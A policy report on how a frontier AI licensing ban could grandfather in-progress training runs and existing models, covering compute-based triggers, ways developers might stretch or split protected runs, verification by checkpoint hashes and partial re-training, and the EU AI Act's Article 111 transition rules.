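# Grandfathering AI Training Runs and Existing Models When a Frontier Licensing Ban Takes Effect

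## What a frontier licensing ban is and why the changeover needs rules

A frontier licensing ban forbids anyone without a licence from training AI above a set scale or capability. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, which only a handful of companies can afford to make. A stricter version would give the only licence, or one of very few, to a joint project, meaning an international AI development project.

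When such a ban takes effect, some companies will be partway through a training run, the computation that produces or changes a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves). Others will hold finished models that the ban would have forbidden them to make. Lawmakers can stop the runs and withdraw the models, or they can grandfather some of them. Grandfathering means exempting things that existed or had begun before a set date from a new rule, either temporarily or permanently. This report calls an exempted run or model a protected run or protected model.

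### From raw data to released model

Work on a frontier model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and computer code, and the training software gradually adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that this fairly simple approach produces surprisingly broad abilities, from translation to writing software.

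Pretraining a large model occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and some of them fail. The developer therefore regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and training state from which the run can resume. This means a run need not be a single event. A company can stop at a checkpoint, keep the file for six months and resume in another building or country, or it can train two different models from the same file.

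Post-training comes next. The developer shapes and extends the pretrained model, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success. The company can always add another round, so this stage has no natural end. Staff often use the model internally before any customer sees it. The company may then release it as a chatbot, sell access that other firms build into their products, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Anderljung and colleagues warn that the model's risk may shift even after release, as people discover new ways to enhance it.

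Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for pretraining is to multiply the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. A hypothetical model with 300 billion weights and 11 trillion training tokens would need about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the same figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and a figure 10,000 times smaller for the older GPT-2. He considered another 10,000-fold increase possible by 2030, to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Growth at a steady rate from GPT-4 to that level would pass roughly 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2026, though this is an interpolation, not an estimate for any actual model.

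FLOP are useful in law because a company can count them before training. Regulators often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, so governments have used computation as a proxy for capability and risk, as Belfield explains. By 2024, 10²⁶ FLOP had emerged as a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier models by their potential for dangerous capabilities, but concede that this definition is too imprecise for regulatory use.

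A company with enough free hardware could start a training run and cross a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of hearing that a ban was coming. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (a realistic rate for good hardware of a few years ago), performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day and would pass the threshold in 29 days.

Some frontier training runs would probably be in progress on the day a ban took effect. Belfield estimated that five to ten companies matter, and that each can do a frontier run only once or twice a year, with runs lasting months. If a run lasts three months, an average of one to five would be in progress at any time.

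### What a licence adds to reporting and testing

Lighter forms of regulation leave the developer free to proceed. Anderljung and colleagues list three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to show regulators what companies are doing, and a way to secure compliance, of which licensing is the most demanding. Belfield describes a path from lighter regulation to licensing in which companies would first notify the government of a planned frontier run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually wait for approval, much as operators of rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments already do.

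Under a duty to report, a training run is lawful unless the authority intervenes, whereas under a licensing ban it is unlawful until the authority approves it. Drafters of a reporting law therefore have little trouble with the changeover, since a company in mid-run can file the form and keep training. Under a licensing ban, the company must stop unless the law protects the run or the company already holds a licence on the first day, which requires a licensing office that is already working.

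Licensing is an old idea by the standards of AI policy. OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models in 2023, before the political mood in Washington turned against regulation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. A Senate framework published the same year by Sen. Blumenthal's office would have made licences conditional on testing before deployment, risk management and the reporting of harmful incidents.

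The American proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ a good deal in what they would make subject to permission:

- The FRONTIER Act is mostly about visibility. In a summary of its July version, the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a new Commerce Department official who would receive registrations and incident reports and license the outside bodies that check the developers. The developers themselves would need no licence to train.
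- Senate bill S. 2938, from 2025, would oblige developers to take part in a federal testing programme and would bar deployment by anyone who had not complied, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to the copy on Congress.wiki.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a full licensing regime, but the licence attaches to release and leaves training alone.
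- Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would license the company. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes it as a framework, not yet an introduced bill. Companies valued at $1 billion and above could operate only with the consent of Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority for their charters.

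Who needs protection depends on these distinctions. A release licence applies when a company releases a finished model to customers, so a run in progress can continue and the company can use the result internally. Under a charter, every run and every model depends on the standing of its owner. Only a training licence requirement makes the computation itself an offence partway through a run. The categories can overlap, however. Hashim and colleagues report that a further proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would allow the government's AI testing centre to limit how fast capabilities grow or the inputs to frontier development. A low enough limit on inputs would stop a large run, just as refusing a licence would.

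### How one project could become the only lawful developer

Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs at facilities with extensive security controls. He imagines it starting as a pilot that would "fold in remaining projects" in a later phase. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. A licensing ban could achieve a similar result much faster, by either of two routes.

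A statute or treaty might name the project as the sole licensee, or it might set licence conditions so demanding that nobody else could meet them. Security requirements could have this effect. RAND, an American research institute, has defined five levels of protection for AI systems, and in 2024 Belfield wrote that no company met even the third. A licence that required the fifth would have excluded every company. Belfield also suggests that governments could let only compliant developers accumulate large numbers of chips. An unlicensed company would then lack both the legal permission and the chips to train a frontier model.

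Interrupting a training run harms a company much more when a joint project holds the only licence, so legal protection for the run matters more too. Where licences are open to all, a company whose run has to stop can apply, meet the conditions and resume from its last checkpoint. Under an exclusive licence, the company has nothing to apply for, and its half-trained model is worthless to it unless the project takes the model over or the law protects the run.

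### Four questions for the drafters

A changeover rule must specify which event qualifies a party for protection, the date by which it must have happened, what a protected party may still do, and when protection ends. These choices determine how the rule treats each company in the following hypothetical example. Legislators introduce a ban on 1 March and pass it on 1 June, and it takes effect on 1 December. Company A begins pretraining on 15 April. Company B finished pretraining in February and spends the rest of the year on post-training. Company C has used a finished model internally since January but has not released it.

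Protection depends first on which event qualifies. If it is the start of pretraining, all three companies may be protected. If it is the end of pretraining, B and C already qualify, but A has to finish in time. If it is release, none of them qualifies yet, but C could within an afternoon by opening its model to customers. An event that is easy to bring about is weak evidence of serious prior investment, and requiring release may lead companies to release models before they have finished checking them.

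Legislators choose the cutoff date separately from the test. The cutoff date is the date by which a run or model must have reached the stated stage to be protected. It can fall before the effective date, which is when the ban begins to bind, here 1 December. If the cutoff is 1 March, A gets no protection under any of the three tests. Moving it to 1 December leaves nine months in which A can make progress and a fourth company that had planned no run can begin one. Legislators could also impose a standstill, a temporary duty not to begin or enlarge an activity while they agree on the permanent rule.

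The rules also need to define what protection allows. B might be allowed to finish post-training, or only to store the checkpoint. For a finished model, the choices include whether its owner may sell access to it, train it further or use it to help build a successor. The permission to train further matters most, because without a limit a company could add post-training to an old checkpoint year after year until it had what is in substance a new frontier model, still treated as if it predated the ban.

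Finally, the sunset is the date or event that ends protection, such as a fixed calendar date or the licensing authority's decision on an application. If the law has no sunset, protected models remain lawful indefinitely.

The four answers also affect one another. A late cutoff date does less harm if protection expires after three months and covers only storage, and an early one achieves little if the runs and models it protects can grow without limit.

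### Why neither simple answer works

The simplest rule would stop every run and withdraw every model on the effective date. This would treat the same danger the same way, whether it came from a run in progress or an existing model. But it would waste months of work and the large fraction of a company's computing power that a frontier run takes up. It would also hurt companies that began their runs when nobody was seriously proposing a ban, and customers who built products on a model that was openly on sale, though neither group broke any law.

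The opposite rule would protect everything that exists on the effective date. This respects lawful investment, but it also rewards companies that hurried. Suppose a company puts the chance of a ban at one in four and expects that, under a ban, a protected model would be worth $8 billion more to it than an unprotected one. It should then be willing to spend up to $2 billion extra to get the model ready in time. A stricter ban makes the exemption worth more because fewer competitors can follow. If the ban left a joint project as the only other developer, the exemption would be about as valuable as it could be. The result is a rush, in which companies bring forward or enlarge their activity to get ahead of a cutoff or effective date.

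Full protection also exempts the largest training runs to date, even though the danger of the largest runs is the ban's whole rationale. Anderljung and colleagues argue that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and that regulators should assume the next generation of leading models could have them. The models finished just before a ban would be that next generation. They would be larger than their predecessors, and regulators would have less experience of their use.

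The conflict between fairness and safety is sharper for some runs than for others. Companies have the strongest claim to fair treatment for work they began long before anyone expected a ban, and that work tends to produce the older and better-understood models. A company that started a very large run after the bill appeared had some warning, and its model is the newest. A rule that distinguishes by date can therefore gain a good deal of safety while giving up relatively little fairness. But it is hard to define what counts as warning, because most bills never become law and a company can reasonably object to stopping work each time a legislator publishes one.

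### Where matters stood in late 2026

In the United States, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, as Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported. No such treaty is in force internationally, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, has drafted an agreement that would restrict large training runs.

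The November elections improved the prospects of some legislation but did not make a licensing ban likely soon. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They are four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto from President Trump, who holds that power until January 2029. Democrats also disagree about licensing, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that an executive order already rules out mandatory licensing before new models come out. At the start of December there was still no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain, according to Associated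 Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), although a new campaign group had begun to press for a halt to all frontier development.

This delay is part of the changeover problem because companies can see a ban coming. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after passage, though emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once. At Belfield's rate of one or two frontier runs a year, each company could complete one to three in that time. The Act has not passed, so the 18 months have not begun. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors of any ban will have to reintroduce it and choose its dates again.

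## Deciding and proving which training runs were under way

Besides setting dates, the law has to define the event that must have happened by the cutoff date. Run A, a hypothetical pretraining run (unrelated to Company A above), is planned at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the cutoff date, its developer has completed 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 60%, and has released nothing. On the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, that is about 52 days of work, with 35 to go.

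### Six possible triggers

The earliest event a law could use is an order for chips. This would protect companies that are already training, like Run A's developer, and those that have committed money to a run but cannot begin until the hardware arrives. But an order is poor evidence of any particular run, because the same chips can serve customers, train smaller models or, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out, run climate simulations. A company could also qualify with an order it is free to cancel. Even a company with a firm order has a weak claim to protection, because it can still rent the chips out.

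If a run qualifies for protection once it starts, Run A is protected, and so is any run whose developer has processed a single batch of data. If Run A is divided into 100,000 steps of one batch each, a step takes 75 seconds on the cluster. A company could therefore briefly start runs for five different designs in one morning and decide after the cutoff date which one to continue.

A compute threshold is harder to meet through paperwork alone. If the law required 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, Run A would qualify. (The draft treaty mentioned earlier would set its limit a hundred times lower.) Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, favour compute as a regulatory trigger partly because regulators can verify it after training. Qualifying is expensive because the company has to pay for the operations, but they count whether or not they improve the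 model, so a company short of time could train on repeated or poor data. A fixed threshold also favours larger runs. A developer that has done 0.9 × 10²⁶ of a planned 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP is three-quarters finished but gets no protection, while Run A is protected at 60%.

Run A loses protection if the rule requires pretraining to be complete by the cutoff. That requirement protects only developers that have used their whole pretraining budget and have a usable base model, so it leaves out the half-trained runs that make the changeover difficult. The developer also decides when pretraining ends, so Run A's developer could have stopped the day before the cutoff, called the result a finished base model and treated the remaining 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP as post-training.

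Requiring finished post-training would protect only models that are ready for use, and Run A is far from ready. Post-training also has no natural end, so a developer with a base model could meet the requirement by training it on example answers for a few days, then continue training.

Using release as the test protects models that customers already depend on. Outsiders can observe release more easily than any other event, and the EU AI Act uses a version of this test, based on the date a provider places a model on the market. Run A fails this test too, though its developer could have qualified by selling access to an unfinished checkpoint in time. A law could prevent this by requiring real use, such as a minimum number of paying customers for a month, but that would penalise companies that test for a long time before release.

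For partly completed runs, the amount of computation already done is probably the best of these tests. It roughly tracks what the developer would lose, and nobody can perform 10²⁶ FLOP overnight to qualify. The test works only if the law also defines where a run begins and ends.

### Moving the edges of a run

A developer whose run has qualified has a reason to fit as much training as possible into it, most simply by raising the planned size. If Run A's developer changes the target from 3 × 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP after the cutoff date, the protected run becomes ten times larger, and the work done by the cutoff falls to 6% of the total. Holding developers to the plan they had declared by the cutoff would prevent this, but they would then declare enormous plans. The law could instead cap a run's total computation at the declared plan or twice the computation done by the cutoff, whichever is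 smaller. Run A could still finish under this cap, while a company that had trained for only one step to claim protection could train for only one more.

A company with no run in progress can load the last checkpoint of a two-year-old model, train for an hour and claim that the old run had only paused. Shavit describes the opposite trick, in which a developer stays under a threshold by reporting one long run as many short ones, each claimed to begin where the previous one ended. His remedy is to make developers generate their initial weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that an inspector can regenerate them and confirm that no earlier training is hidden in them. A run that starts from existing weights would fail this test, and the law would have to treat it as a continuation of the run that produced those weights.

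Developers can also merge runs, by averaging the weights of two models that share an ancestor or by joining several models as parts of a larger one. Two runs of 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP each stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the merged model combines 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training, as much as Run A had used by the cutoff date.

Distillation transfers ability from one model to another with very little computation. The developer trains a new model (the student) on text generated by a stronger one (the teacher). Generating text takes roughly two operations per weight for each token, so a protected teacher with 300 billion weights can generate a trillion tokens for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a 30-billion-weight student on that text takes another 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The total is less than 1% of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, yet the student may acquire a good part of the teacher's ability.

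Reinforcement learning can add far more computation to an old base model. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on the scale of pretraining would miss capability gains from newer "reasoning" methods. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have partly addressed this problem. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the bill treated a fine-tuned model (an existing model given further training) as a new covered model once the extra training reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Unless such a rule adds successive rounds of training together, a developer can avoid it by stopping each round at 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

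### Counting everything that went into a model

A more general rule would count all the computation that helped make a model what it is, including computation from earlier runs. Splitting a run or building on an old checkpoint would then no longer change the total. The EU AI Act already refers to cumulative training computation, though Caputo thinks regulators would have to interpret the phrase quite broadly to cover what makes reasoning models capable.

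Counting the computation in a model's direct ancestry is fairly simple. The developer starts from the random initial weights and adds pretraining, every later round of training, and the history of any model merged in. Reinforcement learning requires a further decision about whether to count the computation spent generating attempts. If a developer keeps one attempt in ten, generation takes 20 operations per weight for every token that reaches the training step, and the step itself takes six. Counting only weight updates would record 6 of those 26 operations.

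The law must also specify which arithmetic operations to count. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, built 8-bit integers into a model's pretraining. A law that counted only floating-point operations could miss part of such a run. SB 1047 also counted integer operations.

The causal-history rule is unworkable when applied to training data. Web text now includes so much AI output that almost any new model has several frontier models in its causal history. If the law counts a teacher's whole training run toward each student's total, a university model trained with 10²¹ FLOP would be treated as a 10²⁶ FLOP model because its data included a few pages generated by a 10²⁶ FLOP model. If the law counts only the computation used to generate the text, the distilled student described above counts as 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP and escapes the restriction. Drafters could exempt data that provably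 existed before chatbots became common, say before 2021, but a model trained only on such data would lack information about anything that happened later. A developer often cannot find out which model generated a dataset it bought, or how much computation went into that model. Failed experiments and AI-written training code raise the same difficulty, since both helped to produce the final model.

A workable rule would probably count everything in the direct line of descent and any teacher model whose output the developer deliberately used in bulk, but nothing else. The rule would still miss some distillation through bought data.

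The law should count only the computation in the run at issue when deciding whether that run qualifies for protection. Otherwise, a company with an old base model of 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP could add 0.2 × 10²⁶ in six days and claim to have crossed 10²⁶ before the cutoff date. The law should still count the model's whole ancestry when it limits how large the protected model may become.

### From declaration to sealed checkpoint

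Run A's developer now has to prove its figure of 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator has to watch for false reports in both directions, because the developer gains by overstating how much training it did before the cutoff date and by hiding extra training it does afterwards.

The proof would start with a baseline declaration, due by the cutoff date. The developer would state where the run is taking place, what hardware it uses, how the model is designed, how much computation is planned and how much is complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), separates checking declared uses of AI chips from finding undeclared ones. Grandfathering makes the search for undeclared runs less urgent at the cutoff date, because a developer that wants protection has to declare its run.

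The developer lodges its declaration together with a cryptographic hash of its latest checkpoint, a string of a few dozen characters that a standard formula computes from the file. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash, so if an inspector later asks for the checkpoint, the developer must produce exactly the file it had when it lodged the hash. The regulator needs to store only the hash, so the developer can keep its weights secret.

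That file must contain more than the weights. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that, to resume training faithfully, an inspector also needs the optimizer's state (the running averages that shape each update), the state of the random-number generator and the position in the training data. A developer can hash each piece separately and arrange the hashes in a tree under one signed hash, as *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed. An inspector can then check one part of the record without receiving all of it.

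A hash proves that a file existed but doesn't show how it was trained, so a company could lodge the hash of an old, downloaded or stolen model and claim it was a checkpoint from partway through a new run. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that links hashed checkpoints to batches of training data, but acknowledges that the ledger exposes tampering without verifying that the training was correct. A company could also lodge fifty hashes and later reveal whichever file suited it. The regulator would have to tie each hash to one declared run and be able to demand any of the files.

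Training logs record how a checkpoint was produced, including the batches of data, the model's prediction error and the size of each update. The developer writes these logs and can invent them. In the system that Xia and colleagues built, the company doing the training must seal its logs before the auditor randomly chooses which steps to check. The company cannot change the logs after that, but the entries could already be false when it seals them.

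Skipped work was also hard to detect from the logs. Xia and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights in 200-step runs and planted faults in them. Their scoring ranked 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights) among the most unusual log entries, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. A company that claimed 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP but had done much less would be hiding skipped updates.

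Chip invoices, cloud bills and electricity records allow a cruder check by showing the most computation a developer could have done. This check is harder to fake because some of the records come from other companies. If they show that only 20,000 chips were running during Run A's 52 days, the developer could have done no more than about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same speed per chip.

Shavit proposes getting finer evidence from the chips themselves. Software built into each chip would occasionally save the portion of the weights the chip holds and log a hash of it, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. For a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP by an owner of 100,000 chips, he calculates that about 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of finding a participating chip within 30 days of the run's end. His formula assumes one snapshot per chip every ten days and covers runs that go on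 to reach twice the stated size. But many of the chips already sold when he wrote lacked the necessary security features, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) put this kind of logging one to five years away. A regulator that had to act sooner would depend mostly on the invoices and electricity records.

### Re-running part of the training

An inspector can test the developer's training history by repeating part of it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) introduced the basic method to check a developer's claim to own a model. The developer saves regular checkpoints and records the data used between them. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, restarts training from the earlier one with the recorded data and compares the result with the later one. The method was meant to catch cheats who use less computation than honest training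 takes, and a developer that overstates how much training it had done by a cutoff date would be cheating in the same way. Later researchers found ways to fool the original version.

Even an honestly reported training run may not give exactly the same result when repeated. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash and colleagues, 2026) notes that a correct computation can fail an exact comparison for this reason. *SciCheck* (2026) re-runs only short stretches, which are repeatable apart from small rounding differences. Two whole runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models.

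Random sampling catches large frauds easily. If Run A's developer had invented 40% of its recorded segments and an inspector re-ran ten at random, the chance of missing every false one would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Small frauds are much harder to find. Xia and colleagues calculate that ten checks among 200 steps will find a single false step only 5% of the time. A developer may need only one false step to cheat, because it could present half of one run followed by half of another, and only the step joining them would be false.

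Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this gluing and found two signs of it. The weights jump unusually far at the join, and the checkpoints after it show no memory of the data before it. The second sign relies on an effect they measured in several language models, which predict a passage unusually well just after training on it and then gradually lose that advantage. They used the same effect to estimate how much of the claimed data a developer had left out of training, simulating omissions of 5%, 50% and 95% on a small model. Testing only 1% of the data, they could consistently tell segments with even small omissions from honestly reported ones. This is promising for grandfathering, since leaving out data is the obvious way to overstate progress.

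These memory tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training itself. For Run A's first 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would take about 16 hours on the developer's own cluster. Re-running segments takes much more compute. If the developer saved 180 evenly spaced checkpoints, each segment is 10²⁴ FLOP, and re-running ten would take a regulator with 1,000 chips more than nine months. Choi and colleagues suggest letting the developer repeat a chosen segment on its own cluster while saving more frequent checkpoints, until the segments between them are small enough for the inspector to check.

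The experiments so far are tiny compared with a frontier run. The main model in the study by Choi and colleagues had 124 million weights and trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Run A had used about 27 million times as much by its cutoff date. Choi and colleagues also examined models with up to 1 billion weights and found that the memory effect grew with size, although it seemed weaker near the end of training. Xia and colleagues exactly reproduced 2,100 steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, but they used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. This is much easier to reproduce than pretraining.

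The most complete demonstration on a pretraining run comes from the company Gensyn, where Donaghy and colleagues trained a model with 1.6 billion weights. By their account, anyone can replay any single step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. They made every machine do its arithmetic in the same order, which slows the computation somewhat. Replaying the entire run on one machine is still infeasible, so they rely on many people each checking a few steps. They also published all the training data, which few frontier developers would do.

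Several of these methods need preparation before training starts, which is a particular problem for grandfathering. Choi and colleagues derive the initial weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so that a developer cannot start from the finished model and construct a false training history for it. Gensyn's exact replay requires special software throughout training. Run A's developer began before anyone asked for either, so an inspector would have to rely on whatever checkpoints and data records the developer had kept, together with statistical tests that Choi and colleagues describe as not provably robust. Governments could improve the evidence by publishing a standard for training records well before any ban is proposed.

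Post-training is even harder to verify. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data during training, so the developer cannot commit to the data in advance, and the protection against invented histories fails. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this as a limit of the method Choi and colleagues proposed. If a law is triggered by the completion of post-training, or caps reinforcement learning after the cutoff date, enforcement will depend heavily on chip records and the developer's declared totals.

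Developers will also resist handing over data, weights and code. Shavit proposes that the inspector run the checks on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust, so the secrets never leave it. Zero-knowledge proofs would go further by letting a developer prove mathematically that a computation took place without revealing its contents. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgul and colleagues, 2025) reports progress with them but explains that training is much harder to prove than the use of a finished model. In 2023 Shavit considered these cryptographic methods too inefficient for the largest runs.

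Baker and colleagues expect that it will remain possible to circumvent checks using chips and external sensors until substantial further research and development is done. They consider whistleblower programmes the method closest to ready, and interviews with staff would also need relatively little preparation. The engineers who worked on Run A would know when it began, which checkpoint it started from and roughly how far it had got by the cutoff date.

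## The EU AI Act's rule for models already on the market

The EU AI Act avoids most of these problems of proof because its rule depends on when a model was released, not on how far its training had got. The cutoff date, 2 August 2025, has passed, so it is now possible to look at what developers did around it.

The Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their products. The company that develops such a model and markets it under its own name, called the provider, must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider does not need permission to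 train or release a model.

### Article 111 after the July 2026 amendments

Article 111(3) of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act gives providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. The cutoff date is also the date the duties took effect, so a provider that released a model on 2 August 2025 had to comply at once, while one that released a model the day before had two years. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, so providers had a year's warning.

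Legislators changed other parts of Article 111 in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is the first formal set of amendments to the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rule for general-purpose models stayed as it was. With the amendments, Article 111 works as follows:

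| What is already on the market | Released before | What the older product's provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems tied to regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Nothing, unless the design changes significantly |
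| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | The high-risk date that applies | Comply by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| AI components of certain large EU databases and IT systems | 2 August 2027 | Comply by 31 December 2030 |
| Systems that generate synthetic text, images, audio or video | 2 August 2026 | Mark their output as AI-generated by 2 December 2026 |

High-risk systems are AI products for sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety function in a medical device. The original text set one cutoff date for them, 2 August 2026. The Omnibus tied the cutoff to the start of the high-risk rules and postponed that start, so the cutoff moved 16 months later for stand-alone systems and two years later for those tied to regulated products. Under the original text, a company that launched a hiring tool in October 2026 would have had to comply with the high-risk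 rules. Under the new text, it can keep selling the tool indefinitely without complying with them, provided it does not significantly change the design or intend the tool for public authorities.

According to the recitals to the EU's Omnibus, if a manufacturer lawfully supplied at least one unit before the cutoff date, every later unit of the same type and model is also exempt, with no extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. This gives manufacturers a clear reason to rush out a first unit, though any rush would come shortly before December 2027 or August 2028.

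A general-purpose model loses its protection after a fixed time, even if it hasn't changed, while a high-risk system keeps its protection until its design changes. A licensing ban that copied only one of these limits would leave a gap. If the ban had only a time limit, a company could keep enlarging a protected model until the protection expired. A limit on changes alone would let a company use a dangerous model forever, as long as it didn't modify the model.

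The Act also prohibits some practices outright, with no exemption for older high-risk systems. The Omnibus added bans on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans cover both the use and sale of these systems from 2 December 2026, so companies had about four months to adapt or withdraw existing products. The EU has therefore protected existing products much less from bans than from regulation. But these bans are narrow and target conduct that many countries already punish, and few people would argue that investments in such products deserve protection.

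The new high-risk dates became law six days before the old rules would have applied. Legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. A licensing ban could be postponed too if the licensing office opened late. Companies that expected a postponement would have less reason to hurry or prepare.

### When an old model becomes a new one

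Article 111(3) does not define how much a provider can modify an old model before it becomes a new one. The law firm Simmons & Simmons complained about this a month before the cutoff date in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), and wanted every modified version of an old model to share the original's protection. Otherwise, it warned, a retailer that slightly adjusted an old model for its own chatbot might have to comply immediately while the original provider did not. The retailer would also have to document its changes to a model that had no documentation yet.

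The European Commission answered this question 15 days before the cutoff, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin at the start of its large pretraining run. Anything the provider later does to the model, before or after release, is part of the same lifecycle and does not create a new model. The two-year period covers an older model throughout that lifecycle.

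Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider only has to document its own changes.

Suppose a company released a model in May 2025 after training it with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the company leaves the model unchanged, it has until August 2027 to comply. If it adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning in 2026, twice the original training, the Commission's reading is that this is still the old model and the deadline stays the same. An unrelated company doing the same work would become a provider with immediate duties once it had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If that company neither knew nor could estimate the size of the original training,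 the threshold would drop to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The Commission had considered treating both companies alike. *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, reports that the Commission's earlier working documents applied the one-third test to the original provider too. Under that version, the first company in the example would have had a new model after adding 10²⁵ FLOP. Clifford Chance finds that the final guidelines support the argument that an original provider keeps its protection when it modifies an old model, unless the modification is a new large pretraining run, but it considers some questions unsettled.

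The broad definition of a lifecycle makes sense for new models because their providers must assess systemic risk continuously, even when additional training does not create a new model. Providers of old models do not have that duty until August 2027. Since the definition treats additional training as part of the same model's lifecycle, a provider can add a great deal of capability to an old model before then without losing the exemption. For a licensing ban, the abandoned one-third test would be a better starting point, provided that it added up successive rounds of training.

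The scope of the exception for new pretraining is also uncertain. The Commission describes a large pretraining run as the foundational run that builds a model's general capabilities. A provider that loads an old checkpoint and trains it on several trillion more tokens could call this either further development or a new foundation. OpenAI made this kind of classification in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), which states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model and that the summary applies to all later releases in the same lifecycle. Outsiders cannot easily check how a developer makes this distinction.

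The European Commission is stricter when it counts computation. To decide whether a model has passed 10²⁵ FLOP, it includes the computation used to train any weights that the provider merged in or started from. It also includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data the provider later threw away. This is close to the direct-descent rule described earlier, but it leaves out one large item, the training of the teacher model in distillation. The distilled student in the earlier example would therefore stay well below the systemic-risk threshold.

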